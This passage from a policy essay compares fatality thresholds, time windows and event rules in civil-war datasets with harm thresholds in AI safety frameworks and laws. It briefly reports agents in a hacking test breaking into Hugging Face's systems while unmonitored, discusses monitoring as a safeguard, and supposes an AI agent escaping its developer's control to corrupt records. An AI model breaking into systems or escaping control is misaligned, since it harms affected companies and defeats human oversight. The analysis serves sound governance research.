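Its scenarios may already have moved towards the lower threshold. One catastrophe in the Astra system card is an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold but well above California's. Developers could make such shifts easier to check by recording, beside each tier, the smallest attack their staff considered and the help an attacker would need to carry it out.

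### Treating a threshold as crossed

Test results are often ambiguous. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Astra's cybersecurity results are the clearest example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI immediately tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after more tests. If the company had waited for that confirmation, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

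Even the later evidence left room for judgement. In one assessment, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take control of a well-defended operating system. The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But none of Astra's attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target.

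The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone had to decide how many systems are enough and how well protected each must be. Coders of war data make the same kind of decision when they judge whether an armed group is organised enough to count.

OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out would not work for a conflict dataset. If the dataset included every conflict in which nobody could rule out 1,000 deaths, it would wrongly count many smaller conflicts as wars. A developer can tolerate false alarms more easily, because they take time and computing power, while a missed threshold could put a dangerous model into use without adequate safeguards. But the practice requires a threshold, and OpenAI has not set one for manipulation.

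### When the harm number still matters

A developer could argue that the number in a harm definition matters much less for capability testing than for a war dataset. Researchers on armed conflict count deaths afterwards, so their threshold determines which wars they record, whereas capability tests are meant to find the danger before anyone dies. OpenAI points out that significant safeguards may be needed even for harms that have never happened.

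This argument is mostly right for abilities that a developer already tests. Astra's attack on the browser would have been just as alarming if OpenAI's definition had set the threshold at 50 deaths or 50,000. But the argument doesn't apply to abilities that the definition excludes from testing, as it may have done with persuasion.

It also assumes that the tests are reliable and safe to run. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. Running a test can also cause harm. Agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because the company had underestimated it.

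The size of the harm also matters when a company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it judges the remaining risk. One safeguard it accepts is monitoring that stops malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm". A monitor that takes two days to identify an attacker might be quick enough to prevent thousands of deaths but too slow to prevent 50.

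In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. This assumption is reasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands, but a poisoning that killed 60 people might take fewer steps, so a single answer could matter more.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether OpenAI made its safeguards stricter when it adopted the lower threshold. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the 2025 document generally gives no level of assurance for safeguards. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a company could use that same phrase whether it meant to prevent 50 deaths or 5,000.

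## Choosing the number of deaths or dollars

Someone choosing between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 5,000 needs to know what the choice will change. Sambanis tested this for civil wars by fitting the same statistical model to twelve codings of when wars began between 1960 and 1993. The model estimates how a country's yearly risk of a new civil war varies with ten conditions, including income, population, ethnic make-up, oil exports and economic growth. Sambanis took the data on those conditions from the same sources each time and, as far as the codings allowed, used the same countries and years, so any large change in the results had to come from how researchers had coded the wars.

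### One model and twelve lists of wars

Across nine of the lists, the number of war starts ranged from 58 in Roy Licklider's to 116 in Patrick Regan's. Regan's list is long partly because he used a threshold of only 200 deaths.

Even datasets that use the same threshold can list different wars. An early version of the Uppsala and Oslo data, compiled by Nils Petter Gleditsch and colleagues, and the 1994 Correlates of War list both defined a war by 1,000 deaths, but the correlation between their war starts was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because Gleditsch's team required 1,000 deaths in a single year, while the 1994 list, as Sambanis reads it, counted deaths over the whole war.

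The table gives the lowest and highest estimates from the twelve runs for six of the conditions. A positive estimate means the condition goes with a higher risk of war, and a negative estimate means it goes with a lower risk. The conditions are measured in different units, so a larger estimate in one row does not mean a stronger effect.

| Condition | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
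| Income per person | −0.114 | −0.039 |
| Population | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Political instability | 0.131 | 0.382 |
| Ethnic fractionalisation | −0.006 | 0.524 |
| Oil exports | −0.060 | 0.371 |
| Economic growth | −1.218 | 0.816 |

Poorer countries and more populous ones had a higher risk of civil war whichever list Sambanis used. But the estimate for income was almost three times as large with one list as with another, so the choice of list changes how much a rise in income would appear to reduce the risk.

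Ethnic fractionalisation measures how finely a population divides into ethnic groups. It appeared to have no connection with civil war when one list was used, but was among the clearest risk factors when another was used. A government's decision about whether to worry about ethnic divisions would therefore have depended on which list it used.

The swing in the estimates for economic growth is less informative, though it looks even worse. None of the twelve estimates was statistically significant, meaning large enough, relative to its likely error, that chance would seldom produce it. Estimates of a weak effect often fall on both sides of zero. Sambanis also suspects that some wars are misdated. War damages growth, so a researcher who dates the start of a war a year or two late will find poor growth "before" the war that the fighting caused.

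Dates may also explain why the results for income and population were so robust. Both change slowly, so moving the start of a war by two years hardly changes their values. For the same reason, they are useful for identifying countries with a lasting tendency to civil war but are poor predictors of when a war will start.

Sambanis found less agreement about what keeps a war going. In the list of wars by Gleditsch and colleagues, an ongoing war was less likely to continue in a richer country (an estimate of −0.197). In an expanded version of a list that Sambanis had compiled with Michael Doyle, it was more likely to continue in a richer country (+0.197). Both estimates were statistically significant.

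### Wars compared with all conflicts

The twelve codings differ in several rules at once, so most of these contrasts can't isolate the effect of the death threshold. Two lists coded by Gleditsch's team come much closer to doing so, one of wars with at least 1,000 deaths in a year and the other of all conflicts with at least 25. Sambanis argues that differences in results between the two lists must come from the death threshold, because the same people coded both.

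The estimate for ethnic fractionalisation was 0.317 (standard error 0.258) for wars only and 0.524 (standard error 0.180) for all conflicts. The standard error indicates how far chance would typically move an estimate, and researchers usually call an estimate significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimate for wars is only 1.2 times its standard error, while the one for all conflicts is 2.9 times. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that ethnic divisions matter for armed conflict in general but not for civil war.

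That conclusion is too strong. The gap between the estimates is 0.207, and if they were independent, its standard error would be about 0.31. The two lists share many conflicts, which probably makes the true error smaller, but the estimates would need a correlation of about 0.95 for the gap to be statistically significant. The result for wars is equally compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one for all conflicts.

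A lower threshold can make a result significant without making the effect any larger, because it adds cases. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so twice as many conflicts would cut them by about 30%. Sambanis repeated the comparison with a rule that also counted new wars in countries already at war. Under that rule, the estimate for the share of Muslims in a country's population was 0.002 for both wars and all conflicts, to three decimal places, but the standard error was 0.002 for wars and 0.001 for all conflicts. The factor was significant only for all conflicts.

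The results for political instability are better evidence that large and small conflicts have different causes. Under the same rule, the estimate for instability fell from 0.284 for wars to 0.134 for all conflicts and was no longer significant. A shortage of data can't explain the loss of significance, because adding cases should have made a constant effect easier to detect. However, the difference between the two estimates is only about as large as its standard error, and under the other rule instability was significant both for wars and for all conflicts.

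Sambanis also suggests that population may matter partly because of the threshold. Large countries can more easily produce a conflict with 1,000 deaths, so a list with that threshold would overrepresent them. As evidence, Sambanis notes that population lost its significance in one run with Regan's 200-death list. The worry is reasonable, but the other results give it little support. With the 25-death list, under the same rule, the estimate for population was 0.133, four times its standard error and close to the 0.143 for wars only. If the high threshold were creating the effect, lowering it to 25 should have weakened the effect much more.

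### Drugs and mass killing

*Fatality Thresholds, Causal Heterogeneity, and Civil War Research* (Anderson and Worsnop, 2016) surveyed studies of civil war and found that scholars rarely examined their findings at more than one death threshold. Among those who did, nearly half found that their results changed. The share may be lower across all civil war findings, because researchers may be more likely to try several thresholds when they already suspect that the number matters. Still, the proportion is high enough that readers should not assume a finding at 1,000 deaths also holds at 25.

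In Anderson and Worsnop's own example, the link between illegal drugs and the intensity of conflict varied with the threshold. They explain this with a theory in which rebel groups decide to grow drugs during a war, in response to how it is going. Drug crops may then be partly a result of the fighting, and the relationship researchers see could differ between conflicts that stayed small and those that grew.

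Results on mass killing can depend even more on the definition than on the death threshold. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, compared two datasets. One covers democide, a broad category of killing by governments. The other covers genocide and politicide, in which the killers intend to destroy an ethnic or political group. Regime type generally had a significant effect on the onset of democide but not of genocide and politicide. The datasets have different rules about intent and about which killings to include, so applying the same death threshold to both would not be enough to reconcile them.

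*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) sets a threshold of 25 civilian deaths in a year and also requires evidence that the killers meant to destroy or intimidate a particular group. It identifies 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, enough to study different kinds of killer separately. Compared with closed autocracies, electoral democracies had fewer new episodes of killing by governments (estimate −1.32, standard error 0.63) but more by non-state groups (estimate 2.25, standard error 0.64). The gap between these estimates is about four times its own standard error if the two are independent. Combining all the killers gives an estimate of 0.65, which hides this difference.

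This contrast is much clearer than the one between ethnic fractionalisation in wars and in all conflicts. A low threshold helped because it supplied enough episodes to divide into groups, but it would have misled anyone who then analysed them all together.

Butcher and colleagues also found that national income was significantly associated with genocide in their data but not in an older dataset from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group whose data scholars often use to forecast genocide. They suggest that the older data may be noisier. They may be right, but the estimates were −0.61 (standard error 0.21) in their data and −0.18 (standard error 0.28) in the older data. A gap of that size could easily be chance, so this finding needs the same caution as Sambanis's comparison.

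### How conflicts start and how they grow

A high threshold combines two questions that may have different answers. A country appears on a list of wars only if a conflict starts there and then becomes deadly enough:

chance of a war = chance that a conflict starts × chance that it grows past the threshold

Suppose discrimination against a small minority doubles the yearly chance of a conflict from 2% to 4%, but such conflicts are half as likely to grow into wars (25% instead of 50%). The yearly chance of a war is then 1% either way. A researcher using a list of wars would correctly find that discrimination had no effect on the chance of war, but would miss its effect on conflict. A researcher using a list of all conflicts would find that discrimination doubled the chance of one.

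In *Explaining the Severity of Civil War*, Lacina (2006) used data on combat deaths in internal conflicts from 1946 to 2002 to test whether state strength, regime type and cultural characteristics predicted how deadly a civil war became. The factors that determine severity seemed quite different from those that determine onset.

The same split applies to AI harm. Cheap access to a capable model might increase the number of attempted cyberattacks, while slow monitoring might let each attack spread further. An investigator who studied only billion-dollar attacks would see the two effects mixed together. Studying every small intrusion would teach the investigator a lot about attempts, but perhaps very little about the rare attack that nobody contained.

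### Most deaths come from a few wars

A few very large wars account for most war deaths. Sambanis counted 145 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They killed an average of 143,883 people each, but the median was 19,000.

Because of this skew, raising a low threshold removes a much larger share of the wars than of the deaths. Eleven of the 145 wars killed fewer than 1,500 people. If Sambanis had required 1,500 deaths, the list would have lost about 8% of its wars but less than 0.1% of the roughly 21 million deaths. Even a threshold of 19,000, which would remove half the wars, would remove at most 7% of the deaths. Someone deciding where to send peacekeepers might accept that loss, but someone studying how wars begin would lose half the evidence.

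Conflicts with just over 1,000 deaths can also have all the other features people associate with a civil war. Sambanis mentions the Taiwanese revolt of 1947 and the fighting in Croatia in 1992, which met most or all of the other criteria, such as having organised groups on both sides fighting over who should govern. Sambanis prefers a range of 500 to 1,000 deaths to a single number because death counts are too inaccurate to distinguish 950 deaths from 1,050.

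A low threshold can put very different events under one label. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, complain that researchers now use "civil war" both for Syria's conflict, with more than 400,000 deaths, and for any fight between a state and a domestic armed group that kills 25 people in a year. Anderson and Worsnop argued earlier, in *Not All Intrastate Violence is Civil War* (2013), that major and minor conflicts have different origins, so the results of a model that treats them alike can depend heavily on how the researcher built it.

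### Thresholds relative to population

A fixed death threshold also doesn't adjust for a country's population. The war that began in Cyprus in 1963 killed around 1,000 people out of a population of about 578,000, but the founders of the Correlates of War project left it out because they judged the death toll too low. Sambanis points out that even 500 deaths would have been close to one in every thousand Cypriots. In a country of 100 million, one in every thousand would be 100,000 people, and every dataset would include a war that killed that many.

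In Oman's Dhofar rebellion, a similar case, an organised group with a political programme and foreign support fought the Sultan's forces in the mountains from 1965 to 1976. Most lists omit it because of its low death toll, although Sambanis reports that it did more damage per head than many of the wars they include.

Sambanis would count a conflict that kills one person in a thousand, even if it falls short of the usual number of deaths. He would also keep a fairly high absolute threshold, because a purely relative one would admit many small clashes in small countries and exclude a war in a country of a billion people until it had killed a million. He warns researchers not to calculate deaths per head from an existing list selected by absolute numbers, because conflicts like those in Cyprus and Oman would already be missing.

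California's threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion is absolute, which makes sense for a state with a very large economy. In a small country, the same threshold might miss severe losses. A cyberattack that cost an island state $600 million would fall well short of it, even if the loss were equal to 12% of the state's yearly output of $5 billion. A regulator there could add a second test, such as losses above 1% of national output.

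Choosing a denominator is harder when a model's victims live in many countries. Dividing the harm by the number of users would be a bad choice, because the largest developers could then most easily stay below the threshold. Sixty deaths would be a negligible rate among a billion users but an alarming one among ten thousand. Like Sambanis's test, a relative test for AI should therefore add events that the absolute threshold misses but never exclude events that exceed it.

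### The case for a high number

A high number makes most sense when crossing the threshold triggers a disruptive response. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company can follow such a rule only if it applies rarely. If OpenAI defined severe harm as a single death, many more capabilities could plausibly lead to it, and staff would be under pressure either to stop work constantly or to weaken the rule.

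A few wars cause most war deaths, which supports OpenAI's argument that a high threshold directs attention to the worst risks. If AI harm follows the same pattern, a developer that plans well for the few largest events will cover most of the expected loss. But some AI harm may be spread thinly across many people, as in the harmful chatbot conversations described earlier. A high threshold for each event could exclude nearly all of that harm, however large the total.

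A developer with a high threshold relies on other policies to handle smaller harms, as OpenAI does. An auditor can check those policies by picking an event below the threshold, such as a poisoning with 300 victims, and asking which team plans for it and which test would reveal that a model could help someone carry it out. The high threshold is much easier to defend if the developer has good answers.

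### The case for a low number

The Early Warning Project, at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, uses statistical models to assess the risk of mass killing. It chose mass killing over genocide mainly because it has to train the models on past events, and genocides are rare. Even with a broad definition of genocide that included the destruction of political groups, the political scientist Barbara Harff found only 36 cases worldwide between 1955 and 1997. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a pattern in the data is a coincidence.

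The project got more cases by broadening the kind of harm it counted. In the data that forecasters use, a state-led mass killing must still involve at least 1,000 deaths, but the killers need not have intended to destroy a group. An AI company with too few cases could also broaden the kind of harm it counts, for instance by studying all serious failures of a type of safeguard, including those that involved no weapon.

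The Early Warning Project also had a political reason. It wanted to issue warnings without joining the fierce arguments among governments and campaigners over whether to call an event genocide. The word "catastrophic" could cause similar disputes in AI, since developers have reasons to resist applying it to their own products. Staff might agree sooner on a neutral label such as "level 3 incident".

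AI governance is even shorter of catastrophes to study than genocide research, but the incident databases hold thousands of smaller events.

A low threshold also keeps cases in which prevention may have worked. Butcher and colleagues set theirs at 25 deaths partly to include attempts at genocide that never reached a larger scale, and they name East Timor in 1999 and Libya in 2011 as possible examples. A dataset that required mass death would omit both, and researchers would struggle to use it to find out whether intervention helps, because the successes would be missing. Similarly, someone who studied only AI attacks that caused at least $1 billion in damage would see only cases in which safeguards had failed.

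However, small events are easier to miss, so a rise in their recorded number may only mean that people have started looking for them. Butcher and colleagues find more low-severity episodes after about 1970 and suggest that better detection may be the reason. The number of recorded AI incidents could rise for the same reason even if the technology were becoming safer.

It is also unclear how far lessons from small events apply to large ones. Lacina's results suggest that a record of minor incidents would be a better guide to how AI harm begins than to how it becomes catastrophic. Developers would still need scenarios, exercises and expert judgement to understand how it escalates.

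These arguments are compatible with using different numbers. A company can set a high threshold for halting development and a much lower one for collecting evidence, as long as it states what each is for. Before setting either, staff could list the events they consider plausible, estimate a range of harm for each, and count how many would be classified differently if the threshold were 100 or 1,000 deaths instead of 50. If almost none would, the exact number is worth less debate than it usually gets.

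### Setting deaths against dollars

Unlike thresholds for war, AI thresholds usually set both a number of people harmed and a dollar amount of damage, either of which is enough to qualify. The ratio between them affects which risks get priority. The July 2025 text of California's law used 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The final version lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion, which doubled the ratio to $20 million per person, though legislators may not have considered the ratio.

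OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is worded too loosely to give an exact ratio, but 2,000 people and $200 billion would fit its wording and give $100 million per person. On those figures, financial harm must be larger relative to deaths to meet the threshold than under California's law. An attack that costs $5 billion and one that kills 250 people are each five times California's threshold, but the first is only one-fortieth of $200 billion, while the second is one-eighth of 2,000. A developer using OpenAI's framework would therefore have more reason to concentrate on biological weapons, and one using California's figures would have more reason to worry about cyberattacks.

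Separate thresholds also miss some events that do both kinds of damage. If an attack on a power grid killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property, it would reach 80% of California's threshold for people and 90% of its threshold for property, but would meet neither. A drafter could fix this by adding the two percentages and counting any event whose total exceeds 100%, which would include the grid attack at 170%. But the drafter would then have to defend equating one person with $20 million of property damage as a deliberate choice, and legislators may prefer separate thresholds to avoid having to do so.

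## Choosing the time window and deciding what is one event

The deaths and damage in the power-grid example were easy to add up because one attack caused them all. When harm builds up over months or happens in many places, a threshold also needs a time window for adding up the harm and an event rule for deciding which harms count as one event.

### Annual and cumulative thresholds

A conflict meets an annual threshold only if it causes enough deaths within a single year, while deaths from the whole conflict count toward a cumulative threshold.

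Sambanis gives the example of a conflict with 600 deaths in one year, three quiet years, and then 600 deaths in another year. A coder using a cumulative threshold of 1,000 deaths may record one war with 1,200 deaths, but one using an annual threshold of 1,000 records no war because neither violent year reaches it.

Under Sambanis's own proposed rule, the first 600 deaths appear to count as one war and the next 600 as another. A war can start in a year with at least 500 deaths, and it ends if the conflict then kills fewer than 500 people over three years. Three careful coders could therefore find zero, one or two wars in the same 1,200 deaths.

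Even a very small conflict will eventually reach a cumulative threshold. Twenty-five deaths a year add up to 1,000 after 40 years. In 2003, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin tried to prevent this by also requiring an average of at least 100 deaths a year. Sambanis points out that their criteria would omit a conflict that killed 900 people over nine years but include one that killed 1,000 over ten, even though both averaged 100 deaths a year.

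An average can also make a war seem to continue long after the fighting has faded. If a conflict killed 3,000 people in its first year and almost nobody afterwards, its average would stay at 100 or more deaths a year for 30 years. Fearon and Laitin record a continuous war in Nagaland, in north-east India, from 1952, but Sambanis could not find evidence of more than about 100 deaths a year there between 1952 and 1961.

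A cumulative threshold with no time limit would work badly for AI products. If a widely used chatbot contributed to five deaths a year, the total would pass 50 in the eleventh year, even though the chatbot had not become more dangerous.

In Mozambique, the choice of rule changes the dates of the wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl applied two rules to the same Uppsala and Oslo data:

| Rule | Years of war in Mozambique |
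|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths in a year | 1972–73, 1981–91 |
| At least 1,000 deaths in total | 1966–74, 1981–92, 2013–16 |

The annual rule gives 13 years of war and the cumulative rule gives 25. Someone looking for the causes of the first war would study 1972 under the annual rule but 1966 under the cumulative rule. The fighting of 2013–16 was at a much lower level, but it counts as a war under the cumulative rule because it involved RENAMO, a rebel movement from the earlier war, and the deaths from decades before are included in the total.

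A coder who uses a cumulative threshold must also decide when the war began. Suppose a conflict kills 300, 500, 400 and 1,100 people in four successive years. The coder could date the war from the first year, when the killing starts, from the third, when the total passes 1,000, or from the fourth, the first year with more than 1,000 deaths. Sambanis thought the Correlates of War coders had given up the annual rule, but he could not tell which of these dates they used after that.

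If coders choose the earliest start date, later deaths can change the record of an earlier year. The 1994 Correlates of War list omitted Algeria's civil war, although it included five other wars that began in 1992. A later edition added the Algerian war and dated it to 1992. Sambanis suggests that the coders may have waited for the death toll to pass 1,000 and then backdated the start, though he says the omission may have been a mistake.

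AI developers have a similar problem with reporting deadlines. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but if deaths build up over months, someone has to decide whether the 15 days run from the first death or the fifty-first. A developer should record both dates, because the date of the first death is more useful for finding the cause and the date of the fifty-first shows when the harm crossed the threshold.

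### One war or several

The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September 2000. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl code it as one war. The Uppsala and Oslo researchers also publish data on pairs of opponents, which show two pairs for 2000 and five for 2001. The five pairs were Israel against the Palestinian National Authority, Fatah, Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine.

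Treating the five pairs as independent cases would give too much weight to anything they share, such as the nature of Israel's government. The groups may also have just started operations at different times, even though the rise from two pairs to five makes it look as if something in 2000 drew new groups into the conflict. Similarly, if a rebel army splintered because the government was winning, data on pairs would misleadingly show a new conflict.

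Pairs are still useful for some questions, such as how a policy aimed at one armed group affects that group. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object to them mainly in research on whole countries, such as studies of why civil wars begin. They count fighting by several armed groups as one war when the groups have the same political stakes and coordinate. In Myanmar, where more than 30 armed groups fought the state at different times, they count three wars between 1948 and 1995.

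The same choice arises if a faulty AI agent deletes five companies' files. An insurer may need five records, because each company has its own losses. A safety researcher who counted these as five independent failures would overestimate how often such agents fail.

Counting new wars in countries that were already at war can change a total considerably. Sambanis's list of civil wars falls from 145 to 119 without them.

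The number of civil wars counted in Colombia depends on how years with fewer deaths are treated. The Uppsala and Oslo data show some conflict there from 1964 to 2013, but at least 1,000 deaths only in 1985, 1992, 1994, 1996, 1999–2002 and 2004–05. Applying the annual threshold strictly would give six short wars. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl find two long ones, from 1948 to 1966 and from 1978 to 2015. They argue that a small dip in deaths does not end the breakdown of sovereignty that they use to define a civil war.

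By the same reasoning, one war can end and another begin while the killing continues. Many datasets record a single war in Afghanistan since 1978. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl code new wars in 1992, 1996 and 2001, each time because a government had fallen and its successor faced armed resistance. A single entry omits three victories that failed to bring peace, so a study that relied on it could overestimate how stable military victory is.

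Developers also need a rule for when an AI incident ends. A developer might close an incident after 90 days without a new report, or only after repairing the fault. The 90-day rule is easier to check, but the fault may remain even if nobody has triggered it lately. If it then reappeared, the developer would record a second incident with the same cause, like the six short wars in Colombia.

### How the Correlates of War rules changed

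Whatever rules a project chooses, it should keep a clear record of any changes. Sambanis had to reconstruct the history of the Correlates of War rules from the project's books, articles and codebooks:

| Edition | Rule on deaths, as Sambanis reads it |
|---|---|
| 1972 | No annual requirement for wars between states. In a colonial or imperial war, the state itself must lose 1,000 people in battle. |
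| 1982 | A civil war needs 1,000 deaths in a year. |
| 1994 | A civil war may add up deaths over several years. Colonial and imperial wars still have an annual requirement, but deaths on both sides now count. |
| 2000–01 | The annual requirement ends for colonial and imperial wars, and some of them become civil wars. |

In 2004, Sarkees denied that the project had ever dropped the annual threshold and blamed poor editing of her 2000 article for the confusion. Sambanis was not convinced, because several project members had read his drafts without correcting him and some codebooks contradicted her.

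He also argued that an annual rule should have given the Correlates of War project a list much like the early Uppsala and Oslo list, which also used an annual threshold. But the 1994 Correlates of War list has two civil wars for Cambodia, while the Uppsala and Oslo list has four. This argument is weaker, because the two projects also had different rules for dividing a conflict into separate wars.

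The disputed change to a cumulative rule seems to have had little effect on the number of wars. The 1994 list included 13 civil wars from 1816 to 1979 that were not on the 1982 list, and Sambanis attributes only two of them to that rule. Changing whose deaths counted could matter a lot for colonial wars. The project originally left out the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya because Britain had lost only 591 people, and added it once Kenyan deaths counted too.

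Readers could not have known any of this without redoing the research. If a new edition lists more wars, they need to know whether more wars occurred or the coding rule changed. Sambanis could not tell whether the coders had applied each new rule to older wars. If they had not, any trend over time may partly reflect when the rules changed. Outsiders could not correct the lists either, because the lists gave the start and end of each war but not the deaths in each year.

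People who keep records of AI harm can avoid this problem with fairly little work. They can date each version of their rules, recode old entries when a rule changes, and store the date and size of each harm along with the final label. Someone who prefers a different time window can then apply it to the dated figures without starting again.

### Six studies repeated with another list of wars

To find out how much these choices matter, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran the statistical models from six published studies using their own list of wars. The table gives one main estimate from each study, with its standard error in brackets.

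| Relationship | Original estimate | Estimate with the new list | Did the main findings hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing power among regions and the survival of democracy after civil war | −0.440 (0.162) | 1.557 (0.723) | No |
| Civil war and primary school enrolment | −0.0154 (0.0066) | −0.0052 (0.0034) | No |
| Civil war and changes of regime in autocracies | 1.118 (0.207) | 0.709 (0.204) | Yes |
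| Poverty of the poorest ethnic group and the start of civil war | 0.321 (0.119) | 0.506 (0.130) | Yes |
| Ethnic exclusion combined with national income, and the start of civil war | 0.0247 (0.0101) | 0.0253 (0.0130) | No |
| Religious diversity and the start of civil war | −2.038 (0.652) | −1.276 (0.869) | No |

The clearest reversal is in the study by Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017). They found that sharing power among regions did not help democracies survive after a civil war. With the new list, regional power-sharing appeared to help.

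Lai and Thyne (2007) had found that civil war reduced education spending and school enrolment. With the new list, none of these effects was significant, and spending and enrolment rose after wars ended. A government deciding how much aid to give schools after a war could reach different conclusions from the two versions.

With the new list, the main findings held in Colgan's 2015 study of oil states and in Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch's 2014 study of inequality. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl suggest that this is partly because oil dependence and inequality change slowly, so the exact date of a war matters less. But one secondary result in the inequality study changed. Power-sharing between ethnic groups, which had shown no effect on the risk of war, now appeared to raise it.

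The other two failures are less serious than they look. Koubi and Böhmelt (2014) argued that excluding ethnic groups from power is more likely to lead to war in richer countries. In the version of their analysis shown in the table, the estimate barely moved but became less significant because its standard error grew. In another version, the estimate fell by about 30%.

Basedau, Pfeiffer and Vüllers (2016) found several links between religion and civil war, but none of the main ones remained significant with the new list. The estimate for religious diversity changed by 0.76, and the standard error of that change would be about 1.1 if the two estimates were independent. The new list supports the link with religious diversity less strongly but does not contradict it.

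Four failures out of six studies do not give a failure rate for the whole field. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl say they selected studies at random, but also that they expected the coding to matter in three of them and chose Colgan's because it met particular conditions.

The changes also can't all be due to death thresholds. In the new list, a war can end with a rebel victory or a peace agreement, whatever the death toll, and several armed groups can belong to one war. The new list also includes civil wars in which foreign troops took part, which Lai and Thyne had left out. Measuring the effect of the time window alone would require changing the window and keeping every other rule the same.

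Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl conclude that the annual threshold in the Uppsala and Oslo data is better than the cumulative one, partly because it gives results closer to their own. That reason will persuade only readers who already accept their definition of civil war.

### "A single incident" in law

The most important event rule for AI is the phrase "a single incident", which appears in both California's law and the federal FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, defines 22 terms, including "critical safety incident", but not "incident". California's definition of catastrophic risk does not explain the phrase either, and no court or regulator seems to have interpreted it since California's law took effect in January 2026.

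California's legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 text, which favours a narrow reading. A developer could argue that they did this to stop linked attacks from being counted together.

The state could reply that one incident may have victims in many places, as when a contaminated batch of medicine poisons patients in several hospitals. This is reasonable when a single cause spreads, but less convincing when someone carries out a new attack each week.

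European law doesn't settle what counts as one event. In draft guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) noted that the act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and that other EU laws use "incident" in ways suited to their own sectors.

The U.S. Oil Pollution Act, in Title 33 of the U.S. Code, offers a clearer model. It defines an incident as "any occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin". Leaks from several ships can therefore be one incident if they have the same origin. A court would not have to read California's AI law this way, but legislators could copy the wording.

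It would help with the earlier example of a terrorist who poisons 20 people in each of six cities. If all six attacks relied on the same instructions from a model, they could reasonably be treated as having the same origin, and the 120 victims would count together.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Harm from many unrelated attackers is harder to group into events. Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 303 in September, so the daily rate in October was about five times September's.

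*Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes the attacks on the two countries as AI-powered. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) attributes many of the Japanese attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's figures do not show how many involved them.

Suppose each of the 830 breaches cost $2 million. The total would be $1.66 billion, well above California's threshold, but each breach would reach only 0.2% of it. Under a rule that requires a single incident, none of the breaches would meet the threshold unless someone could show that they were part of the same incident.

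Investigators could look for a link between the attacks at several levels. One gang may have carried out a hundred of them, or several gangs may have exploited the same software flaw. The attackers may also have had nothing in common except that AI made their work cheaper. That would be the most important cause for a government to understand, but it is probably too general to justify counting 830 crimes as one incident. California's attribution rule could exclude many of the attacks anyway, since it requires a model to act without meaningful human oversight.

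The figure of 830 also depends on what counts as one event. It counts reports from separate businesses, so one failure at a shared supplier could produce dozens of reports. Xinhua adds that the total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

### Ways of adding up scattered harm

One remedy is a rolling window, which can start on any date. It can count deaths from November to February together, where a calendar year might split them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), adds up the deaths that all of one developer's models cause over any 12 months.

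Under this rule, nobody has to establish whether the deaths are linked, but the rule is much stricter for large developers. A company with a billion users would reach the bill's threshold of 100 deaths with one death for every 10 million users. That may be acceptable in a liability bill, which is meant to compensate victims, but a test for catastrophe that used the same rule would add together many small, unrelated accidents.

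The hundredth death would also allow the first 99 victims' families to sue under the bill for the first time. Most of them would still have time, because the bill gives people six years from the discovery of an injury to bring a case.

A rolling window can also miss slow damage. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and corrupts company records for 18 months, causing $1.2 billion of damage at a steady rate, or at most $800 million in any 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, all the thresholds apply per event or over any 12 months. In the full text, however, the property threshold applies only to the 12-month total, so this damage would not count. The institute could fix this by adding the words "or from a single event", which it already uses for deaths.

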